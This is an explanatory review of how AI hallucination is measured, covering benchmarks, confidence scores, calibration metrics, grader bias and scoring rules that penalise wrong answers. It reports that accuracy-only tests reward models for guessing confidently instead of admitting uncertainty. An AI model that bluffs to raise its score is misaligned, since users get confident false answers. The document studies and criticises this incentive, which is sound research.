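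The models in the paper are now several releases old, and newer ones would probably do better. GPT-5.2 without reasoning averaged 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5. But more capable models may still struggle with obscure facts. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about little-known artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the obscure ones. Their explanation is that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure paper in training, so a guess has some chance of being right. Tests built entirely on things that don't exist may therefore make models look more cautious than they are.

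### Developers' own tests

Developers can test models on large numbers of real conversations, which outsiders rarely have. In OpenAI's GPT-5 launch test on ChatGPT traffic, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect. The test is closer to ordinary use than a set of obscure questions, and the low rate is believable. But the conversations are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test or check the grading.

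The developer also decides which conversations to include. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, the document that describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI chose conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. This can exaggerate progress if the new model is compared with that same earlier model, because the test over-represents the earlier model's weaknesses. A new model with just as many weaknesses would look better if they were different ones.

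Developers also publish results on public prompts, and these results show how much the test material matters, even for the same models. For GPT-5's launch, OpenAI tested seven of its models without browsing on two parts of LongFact, which checks the claims in long answers, and on FActScore, an older test of the same type.

| Test | Lowest rate among the seven models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
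| LongFact-Concepts | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 37.7% |

Six of the seven models had a lower rate on LongFact-Concepts than any model had on FActScore. Fan and colleagues note that tests of long answers often use topics well covered on the web, and they consider LongFact too easy for current models. A developer that published only its LongFact results could truthfully report a rate of about 1%, but a user with an unusual question would learn very little from that figure.

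### Languages other than English

Most of these results apply to English. AA-Omniscience launched with questions only in English, many of them from sources in the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries, and Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation. Some of HalluHard's legal questions are based on California bar exams, so a good result might not carry over to other legal systems.

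Some evaluations cover Chinese. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* describes a test of 37 Chinese and American models for both factual errors and unfaithfulness to instructions or context. The two versions of GPT-5 came first and second, with Claude 4 Opus models close behind. GPT-5 did poorly on AA-Omniscience, but that test differs from HKU's in far more than language.

Bengali, the sixth most spoken language in the world, had no dedicated hallucination benchmark until researchers built one. They had GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, write 12,000 hallucinated answers across question answering, summarisation and reasoning, including questions that mix Bengali and English. They then measured how often seven other models recognised these as hallucinations, and how often the models wrongly rejected correct answers. Combined scores ranged from under 8 to about 55 out of 100, depending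 on the model and the task. This is useful evidence that models struggle to judge Bengali text, but Bengali-speaking users would want to know how often models hallucinate when writing it, which the benchmark does not measure.

### One model, several rates

A single average across many tasks would hide most of these differences. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides 9,448 test items into four groups by type of failure: wrong or outdated knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. Gemini 3 Pro had a lower failure rate than GPT-5.2 in three of the groups, but its rate on missing knowledge was 12.8%, more than twice GPT-5.2's 5.6%. Across the 24 models, the rankings on wrong knowledge and instruction-following had a correlation of only 0.26, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

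Wu and colleagues define the hallucination rate as 100 minus a model's score, so every lost mark counts as hallucination. One group of questions tests whether a model can write without commas. A model that uses a comma has failed to follow instructions, but few people would call that a hallucination. Because the combined rate includes these failures, the four separate rates are more informative.

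GPT-5, released in August 2025, is no longer a current model, but it has results in all four of the settings described above:

| Test | What the model had to work with | What the rate counts | GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Memory only | False claims in long answers | About 1% |
| OpenAI's test on ChatGPT traffic | Web browsing | False claims | 4.5% |
| Vectara | A supplied article | Summaries with unsupported content | Over 10% |
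| HalluHard | Memory only | Cited claims that fail either check, and faulty programming responses | 64.8% |
| AA-Omniscience, original version | Memory only | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 81% |

The tests used different versions and settings of GPT-5, and the LongFact figure is for the best results in the GPT-5 family, but these differences can't account for a range from 1% to 81%. Some of the range comes from the formulas, and most of the rest probably comes from the tasks. Writing about a well-documented topic is much easier than recalling a specialist fact or citing from memory a paper that supports a particular claim. Gemini 3 Pro's rates also vary widely, from 13.6% on Vectara's summaries to 61.9% on HalluHard.

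## How is a model's confidence measured?

A hallucination rate is an average over many answers, so it doesn't show which ones to doubt. To identify those, a deployer needs a confidence score for each answer, ideally before the user sees it. The deployer could then block low-scoring answers or send them to a person to check. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and the main practical difference between them is how much access to the model they require.

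### Where the scores come from

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. The simplest confidence scores use the probabilities of the tokens in the finished answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this tends to give longer answers lower scores. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a two-token answer scores 0.90 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.36. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) avoids this by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.95 in both cases. It also offers the lowest token probability in the answer as an alternative score, which could pick out a doubtful year in an otherwise predictable sentence.

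Scores based on the probability a model assigns to the words in its answer take almost no computation. They measure how likely the model was to use those words, not how likely the statement is to be true. When a correct answer can be phrased in several ways, the model may split its probability among them, so each phrasing can get a low score.

A deployer can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but the reply is itself generated text and may have little to do with the model's accuracy. Calibration error is roughly the gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues report that it was above 70% for most models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Every model at the time answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, so a gap that large must have come from overconfidence. Newer models may do better.

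Sampling methods ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the disagreement, so Kuhn and colleagues introduced a measure in 2023 called semantic entropy, which compares meanings. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p(C) is the share of answers in group C, the semantic entropy is

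H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and replies "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" four times and "Sydney" twice. There are three wordings but only two meanings, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if the model named ten different cities. Low entropy means high confidence. The drawback is the cost of the extra answers. Bouchard and Chauhan generated 15 for each question in their experiments, although they note that fewer would do in practice.

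Other methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations behind graded answers, then use it to predict whether new answers are wrong. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou et al., 2026) describes a related method that estimates the risk before the model writes anything. It measures how closely the model's internal representation of the prompt lines up with the gradient of the loss (the direction in which small changes to the prompt would affect the loss most), and takes a weak match as a sign of higher risk.

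Finally, a second model can act as judge. It reads the question and the proposed answer, then labels the answer correct, incorrect or uncertain. Bouchard and Chauhan turn these labels into scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. They also have models judge their own answers in a fresh conversation. Unlike the graders in most benchmarks, the judge has no reference answer, so if both models have learned the same false claim, the judge will probably mark it correct.

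Many deployers can reach a model only through an API, an interface that passes prompts to the developer's servers and returns the output. This rules out some of the methods:

| Method | What it requires | Usable through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token in the answer | Only if the API returns them |
| Stated confidence | One answer | Yes |
| Sampling and comparing meanings | Several answers to the same question | Yes, at extra cost |
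| Internal activations | The model's weights | No |
| Second model as judge | Access to another model, or a second call to the same one | Yes |

Many APIs don't return token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan could not get them for GPT-3.5, one of the two models in their first experiments, so they had to leave out the methods that need token probabilities when testing that model.

### Measuring the quality of a score

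A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It can be calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. It can also discriminate, meaning that correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The four common measures capture these qualities to different degrees.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. With N answers in total and n_b answers in bin b,

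ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it can't show which of the two is responsible for a poor score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

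The error-coverage curve is closest to the decision a deployer faces. The tester ranks the answers by confidence, keeps only the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and plots the share of those answers that are wrong. If the confidence score is useful, the error rate falls as fewer answers are kept.

Suppose a model gives twenty answers. It is 90% confident in ten of them, of which seven are correct, and 50% confident in the other ten, of which five are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. For the Brier score, the seven correct answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the three wrong ones contribute 0.81 each, and all ten answers at 50% contribute 0.25 each. The total is 5.0, for an average of 0.25.

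If the model gives all twenty answers, 40% of them are wrong. If it gives only the ten it is more confident about, coverage drops to half and 30% of the answers are wrong. Withholding the other ten removes five wrong answers and five correct ones.

The table compares these scores with two alternatives for the same twenty answers. The second row corrects the overconfidence by changing 90% to 70%. In the third, every answer has a confidence of 60%, the overall accuracy.

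| Confidence scores | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate at half coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for ten, 50% for ten | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 70% for ten, 50% for ten | 0 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 60% for all twenty | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 40% on average |

Correcting the overconfidence improves the calibration error and the Brier score but doesn't affect AUROC or the error-coverage curve, because the answers stay in the same order. The constant score of 60% is useless for deciding which answers to trust, yet it beats the original scores on calibration error and Brier score. A tester who reported only one of these two measures could therefore recommend the wrong system to a deployer who wanted to filter out false answers.

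A real model has produced a result similar to the third row. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small hobby project published on a forum, found that GPT-4o looked like the best-calibrated model when judged by calibration error alone. Its confidence and accuracy both hardly varied, and they happened to match.

### Why calibration error is not a hallucination measure

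Calibration error does not measure hallucination, although it concerns both confidence and correctness. Kalai and colleagues show this with the example of a model that states 0% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is zero if all its answers are wrong, and 100% if they are all correct, even though it never hallucinates in the second case.

The first counterexample depends somewhat on the definition of hallucination. Kim and colleagues would reserve the term for wrong answers that express no doubt, and an answer with 0% confidence expresses as much doubt as possible. But Kalai and colleagues point out that some users disregard warnings of low confidence, so it may be better to withhold such answers. The second counterexample contains no wrong answers, so it holds under either definition.

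ECE has weaknesses even as a measure of calibration. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) object in *Beyond ECE* that it treats a gap of a given size the same at every level of confidence, and that it can stay small despite severe miscalibration. Suppose 990 of 1,000 answers are perfectly calibrated, while the other ten have a stated confidence of 99% and only five of them are correct. Those ten add about 0.005 to the calibration error, but they may be the most dangerous answers because few readers would think to check them.

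The result also depends on how the tester chooses the bins. If seven of the ten answers at 50% confidence in the earlier example had been correct, separate bins would give a calibration error of 0.20. A single bin covering both groups would give zero, because the overconfidence in one group would cancel the underconfidence in the other. Published calibration errors are therefore hard to compare unless the testers used the same bins.

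### One scale for different scores

Raw scores from different methods are hard to compare. Semantic entropy, for instance, has no fixed upper limit and falls as confidence rises, while a token probability lies between 0 and 1 and rises with confidence. Bouchard and Chauhan converted a range of scores to a common scale from 0 to 1, where higher always means more confident. They also combined the converted scores into a weighted average, with weights tuned on a set of already graded answers.

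An earlier version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* tested the scores on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, using 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks (two each of arithmetic, multiple-choice and open-ended questions). The later version covers four models, giving 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The weighted average of the scores had a better AUROC than the best single score in 18 of the 24 combinations, and a better F1 in 16. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted.

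No score was best in every test. In the first experiments, the lowest token probability did very well on one set of open-ended questions and poorly on one of the arithmetic sets. The judges did worst overall. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.51 for Gemini's answers, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.88 for a score based on semantic entropy. Those judges were weak models by current standards, and Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge that newer ones may perform better.

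A shared scale does not mean that 0.6 from one method is worth the same as 0.6 from another. Take a question with 16 answers, one original and 15 extra samples, that split evenly between two meanings, with identical wording within each group. The exact-match score is the share of the extra answers that match the original, which is 7/15, or 0.47. The score based on semantic entropy is

1 − ln 2 / ln 16 = 0.75

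With only four answers, again split evenly, the score would be 1 − ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.50. The same even split can therefore produce 0.47, 0.50 or 0.75, depending on the method and the number of samples. A score of 0.5 also means different things in different methods. For the judge, it means "I am not sure". Another method measures the similarity of two texts on a scale from −1 to 1 and then rescales it, so 0.5 corresponds to a similarity of zero.

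Bouchard and Chauhan's results also suggest that the scores are not calibrated in the same way. On NQ-Open, a set of open-ended factual questions, Gemini's accuracy rose from 28% to 63% when they kept only the answers that scored above 0.6 on the best sampling method. On SVAMP, accuracy rose from 70% to 85% at the same cut-off, using the best score from token probabilities. If a deployer had used 0.6 in both cases, 37% of the accepted answers would have been wrong in the first and 15% in the second. The comparison isn't a clean test, since both the method and the questions changed, but Bouchard and Chauhan also say that the right cut-off depends on the method, the dataset and how serious each kind of mistake is.

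A common scale is still useful for combining confidence scores. To read the scores as probabilities, a deployer would have to grade a sample of answers to the kind of questions its users ask and fit a curve that maps scores to observed accuracy. If the questions later changed, the deployer would probably have to do this again.

### How the choice of grader can flatter a method

Calculating AUROC requires a grader to judge which answers were correct. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 earlier papers on confidence methods. Eleven used question answering, and only two relied on human graders. The others used a model as grader or software that counts words shared with the reference answer. These graders often marked different answers as correct, so the confidence method that scored best often depended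 on the grader.

Random grading errors do relatively little damage. If a grader flips each mark with probability p, then on average

noisy AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

When p is 0.1, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves closer to 0.5, with the distance shrinking by the same proportion, so with enough answers the ranking of methods stays the same.

Systematic grading errors are worse than random ones because they can change how confidence methods rank. If a grader tends to mark long answers as wrong even when they are right, any method that gives long answers low confidence will seem to predict errors well, when it has only predicted the grader's bias.

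To see how far this could go, Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the most favourable grader for each method and counted how often the method then finished in the top three. They compared this with its record when they averaged the results over several model judges:

| Method | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
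| Perplexity (based on the average log probability) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |

With a favourable grader, counting the tokens in an answer ranked among the top three methods more than half the time. A researcher who tried several graders and published the best result, perhaps believing it to be the most accurate, could therefore make a mediocre method look excellent. The finding doesn't show that any researcher has picked a grader dishonestly.

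Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimated performance could reach 0.04, and using four roughly halved it. A lead of 0.02 measured with a single judge may therefore not show that one method is better than another. They also recommend tasks where software can check correctness exactly, such as programming and mathematics, though those results may not apply to factual questions.

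A related problem is that different papers test their methods on different models, prompts and questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running 16 methods on 17 datasets under the same conditions, mainly with four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It compares methods that use only the text, methods that use probabilities and methods that use activations. The datasets cover question answering, including questions in many languages, as well as summaries, code and calls to software tools.

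Their results give deployers little reason to settle on one method, because how well a method worked depended on the task and the model. The usefulness of stated confidence varied especially widely. Deeper access to the model raised the best achievable performance but did not reliably improve results, so a deployer limited to an API will not always be worse off. Much of the cost often came from gathering the evidence, such as generating the extra answers a sampling method needs, and a comparison of accuracy alone would not include that cost.

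OpenHalDet makes the test conditions uniform, but it does not remove the weakness that Ielanskyi and colleagues identified. One model, GPT-4o-mini, labels every response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, so any mistakes that favour some methods over others could affect the whole benchmark. The main measure is AUROC, so a high-ranking method may still give badly calibrated scores. Li and colleagues also leave abstentions out of the comparison, but a deployer would have to decide whether to count them for or against a system.

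### Hallucinations that the model repeats

Sampling methods depend on a model's false answers varying. Invented details often do vary, as when a chatbot gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation. But a model that learned a common misconception, or whose facts are out of date, may give the same wrong answer every time. A model trained before April 2025 and without access to the web could name Francis as the current Pope in ten answers out of ten. The semantic entropy would be zero, indicating complete confidence. Bouchard and Chauhan warn in their later version that sampling methods are ineffective when the sampled answers vary little.

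Ielanskyi and colleagues say that these methods target only hallucinations that arise from the model's uncertainty, and they call these hallucinations "confabulations". Kim and colleagues use the same word in almost the opposite sense, for errors in which the model confidently gives a wrong answer to every rewording of the question. A claim that a product detects confabulations could therefore mean very different things.

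An experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives some idea of how common repeated errors are. Four leading models each answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether their own two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, so they could be off by about a percentage point.

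| Model | Correct, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, along with 7 to 13 correct answers per hundred questions. That is a good result for such a simple method, which works through any API. However, it removed only about a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers. Agreement was evidence that an answer was right, but the share of passing answers that were still wrong ranged from about 13% for Gemini 3 Pro to about 37% for Claude Opus 4.5.

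Not all of the surviving errors were stable beliefs. Some pairs of answers will have matched by luck, since two is a very small sample, and the judge may have passed some pairs that conflicted. More samples would catch some of these errors, but catching an error that the model makes every time requires outside evidence, such as a search or a reference document.

### Combining everything into one score

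With so many measures to choose from, some researchers have tried to merge them into one. Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose the Composite Reliability Score, which they tested on ten open models and five question-answering datasets. It is the average of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- calibration, which is 1 minus the model's calibration error divided by the largest calibration error among the models tested;
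- robustness, the share of its accuracy that a model keeps when the questions contain typos, paraphrases or substituted words;
- uncertainty, which is AUROC rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1.

Salla and colleagues describe models that score 0.8 or more as suitable for deployment with minimal supervision, those that score 0.6 to 0.8 as suitable with human oversight, and those that score lower as unsuitable for safety-critical use. Only Mistral-8x22B reached the top tier, with a score of 0.81.

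The most serious omission is accuracy. Robustness is the share of its accuracy that a model retains, so a model could be wrong on 70% of questions and still score close to 1 if its wrong answers could be identified from its confidence and typos didn't lower its accuracy. If it still gave users all its answers, most would be wrong. Salla and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure hallucination directly, which is hard to reconcile with recommending minimal supervision for one tier of models.

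A model's calibration score also depends on which other models are in the test. Falcon-7B scores zero because it has the largest calibration error, 0.062, although its confidence was off by only about six percentage points on average. Adding a much worse model to the test would raise every other model's calibration score, even if those models stayed the same.

Some of the published figures don't follow from the formulas. Falcon-7B's three parts average 0.31, but its published composite score is 0.52. LLaMA-3-7B's parts average 0.38, but its published score is 0.57. Mistral-7B's parts average 0.58, which would put it in the lowest tier, but its published score of 0.63 puts it in the middle one. The leading model, Mistral-8x22B, has a published calibration score of 0.91, but the formula gives about 0.50 with its average calibration error of 0.031, or about 0.60 with the best corrected error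 of 0.025. Either value would lower its composite score to about 0.70 at most and leave the top tier empty.

Salla and colleagues found that changing the weights of the score's three parts did not change the order of the models at the top and bottom. This gives some support to the ranking, but not to the cut-offs for deployment. A deployer with only API access also could not calculate the score for its own system as they did, because the uncertainty part requires either switching off random parts of the model as it runs or comparing several separately trained versions of it.

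## How should a test score "I don't know"?

Withholding doubtful answers reduces hallucinations, but on most tests it also lowers a model's score. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. A test that counts only correct answers would give each reply zero, the same mark as "I don't know", while a correct guess would have earned a point.

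Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of marking helps explain why hallucinations persist. Their paper came out as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. They propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model the size of the deduction. They want the best-known tests to make this change, not just specialised hallucination tests.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including an abstention. Under this rule, some guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know", however unsure the test-taker is. An answer's expected score equals its probability of being correct. If there is a finite list of possible answers and at least one is correct, their probabilities must add up to at least one, so at least one answer has an expected score above zero.

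OpenAI gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" when asked for a stranger's birthday, a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it would rank higher on accuracy than a model that always answered "I don't know".

Better tools don't remove the incentive to guess. The proof in OpenAI's preprint applies to any test-taker, including a model that can search the web, because the marking still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. There will always be answers a model can't find, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it.

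The proof shows what the marking rewards, but it can't show how much developers respond to that reward. Kalai and colleagues say developers respond a good deal, because they choose training data, algorithms and model designs partly by their effect on test scores. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI accepts in its article that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", and GPT-5-mini abstained on well over half of SimpleQA's questions even though accuracy dominated the leaderboards when OpenAI trained it.

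Kalai and colleagues also prove that false answers can originate in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. A pretrained model that fits its training text well will still produce errors, even if the text contains none, because generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Errors are most likely on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can correct this by teaching the model to abstain, but the model will then lose points on any test that rewards guessing.

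### Ten influential tests

Kalai and colleagues looked at four popular leaderboards in June 2025 to see how common right-or-wrong marking is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing tests. The other two each cover a single test, either SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, or Humanity's Last Exam. The four leaderboards cover ten different tests, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know".

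GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option. Omni-MATH and MATH check whether the final answer is equivalent to a reference answer, so "I don't know" is marked wrong. SWE-bench runs the model's proposed fix against software tests, so a fix that fails scores the same as a note explaining that the model could not find one.

The exception is WildBench, which uses conversations with real users and has a model grade the responses from 1 to 10. Even WildBench gives little credit for "I don't know". Under its instructions, a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly made-up answer.

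The review covers only ten tests as they stood in mid-2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and some of them reward caution. One, on social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim both running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. But the leaderboard that HELM lists first on its website leaves this test out, which supports the narrower claim that the headline scores give almost no weight to admitting uncertainty.

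### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

p > L / (1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side the correctness threshold, t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 1/2, a penalty of 3 gives 3/4, and a penalty of 9 gives 9/10. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence, assuming the confidence is accurate:

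| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer if the penalty is 3 but abstain if it is 9. The net score has a penalty of 1, so it still rewards answers that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. (OpenAI's preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. This is a slip, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%.)

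On a multiple-choice test, the penalty for a wrong answer must reach a minimum size before it discourages blind guessing. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so guessing breaks even when the penalty is one-third of a point. If the penalty is any smaller, picking a letter at random still gains points on average.

A tester can get the same effect by giving credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, answering again has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scheme into the first one. Kalai and colleagues used abstention credit in their experiment because they think it is easier to understand. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the marks, a guess must be more than 75% likely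 to be right to have a higher expected score.

### Telling the model the rules

The preprint lists several exams that have penalised wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Researchers have also long used such penalties to test software. But students know the marking scheme when they sit an exam, whereas most language model tests that penalise errors apply the penalty afterwards without telling the model.

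Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question and call the result an open rubric. For example, evaluators might tell the model that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For ordinary accuracy, they would tell it that only correct answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess.

It matters that the model is told how the test is scored. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 50.

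| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | −60 | 10 |

A wins if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.67, and B wins if it is higher. If the tester hasn't stated the penalty, the result mostly shows which developer guessed the tester's preferences better. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify by how much. With an open rubric, which states the penalty, A could abstain more when the penalty is high and B could guess more when it is zero, so one model could in principle be best at every penalty.

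A tester can also ask the same questions at several penalties to see whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises, and whether the answers it still gives are accurate enough. The preprint calls this "behavioral calibration". This check doesn't require the model to state a probability, and it tests the decision that matters to a user, whether to answer at all.

### The SimpleQA experiment

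Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree, and ran it with four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, quotes one question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

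They asked the questions with no rubric, then with rubrics equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table shows average scores per question, before and after adding the check, for the two lowest penalties:

| Model | No rubric, penalty 0 | No rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
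| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy (the first column of scores), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. The check raises every score in the other three columns. All of these differences are statistically significant.

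The results support penalties more clearly than they support telling the model about them. At a penalty of 1, the check helps whether or not the question includes a rubric, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the rubric has a separate benefit. Without the check, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 at the same penalty.

When the penalty is zero, the open rubric tells the model never to abstain, so a check that makes it abstain would be pointless. Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore comes from choosing between two attempts, and is not evidence that a model can abstain without losing points. A defender of open rubrics could reply that rubrics state the penalty so that a system can choose a procedure to suit it. That seems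 fair, but it makes the finding that the check "helps across the board" less surprising than it sounds.

### Negative scores at high penalties

With open rubrics and penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they answered without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative average means that the share of correct answers, among those the model chose to give, was below the threshold for worthwhile guessing stated in the prompt, which was 75% at a penalty of 3. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

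The scores without a rubric at these penalties can be calculated from the table above, because the researchers collected those answers once and rescored them at each penalty, according to the instructions published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*. Gemini 3 Pro scores about −0.1 at a penalty of 3 and −1.8 at a penalty of 9, and Grok 4 scores about −0.9 and −3.7. With the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro rises to about 0.3 at a penalty of 3 but is still slightly negative at 9. Even the best of these systems was not reliable enough on obscure facts for a use in which one wrong answer cancels nine right ones.

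It is not certain which OpenAI model was tested. The *Nature* paper lists GPT-5, but the instructions for the code list GPT-5.2. Both give the same total cost, $2,778.56, so they apparently describe the same experiment. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, but it matters for comparing the GPT-5 row with another test.

### How a stated rule reversed a ranking

In a separate comparison of two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini had the higher accuracy without a rubric, as shown earlier. Kalai and colleagues then reran the test with a rubric stating that errors carried no penalty.

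| | GPT-5-mini, no rubric | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, no rubric | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini is now ahead by only 1.6 percentage points, but with 4,326 questions the lead is statistically significant. Its lower accuracy in the original test reflected caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

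GPT-5-mini's original abstentions also seem to have been sensible. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed much the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right. Those guesses would still raise its score on an accuracy leaderboard, even though its wrong answers nearly quadrupled.

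### Change the old tests or add new ones?

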